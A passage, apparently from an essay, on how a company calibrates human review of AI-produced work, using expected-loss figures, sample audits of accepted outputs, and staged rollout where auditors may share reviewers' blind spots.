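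| Rejected | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong and accepted | 0.5% | 18% |
| Expected loss at $1,000 per error | $5 | $180 |

In the left-hand column, the company has good reason to trust the model. Reviewing its work less often is sensible, as it would be for an experienced employee, because each review prevents only about $20 of losses. In the right-hand column, each review prevents the same amount, so the company would also lose little by dropping its present reviews, but it needs better ones or a different way of doing the work.

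Review time doesn't show which column a company is in, because an expert may need only a minute to check a good draft and a tired reviewer may spend just as long on a bad one. Complaints don't show it either if the harm takes months to appear or falls on someone outside the company.

Auditing a sample of the accepted work can show which case applies. If auditors who miss nothing re-examine 50 accepted outputs, they should find about nine errors in the right-hand case and usually none in the left-hand one. At $1,000 per audit, the cost of a review in the middle row of the $4,000 table, the 50 audits cost $50,000, or $5 per task when spread over 10,000 tasks.

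The audit works for a contract summary because a careful enough lawyer can find what an ordinary review missed. For work like a new signature scheme, the auditors may have the same blind spots as the original reviewers, so finding nothing wrong is much weaker evidence that the scheme is secure. The company can still limit how much depends on the result, for instance by introducing the scheme on a few devices first. This keeps L small while e is unknown, but it delays some of the savings from using the AI.
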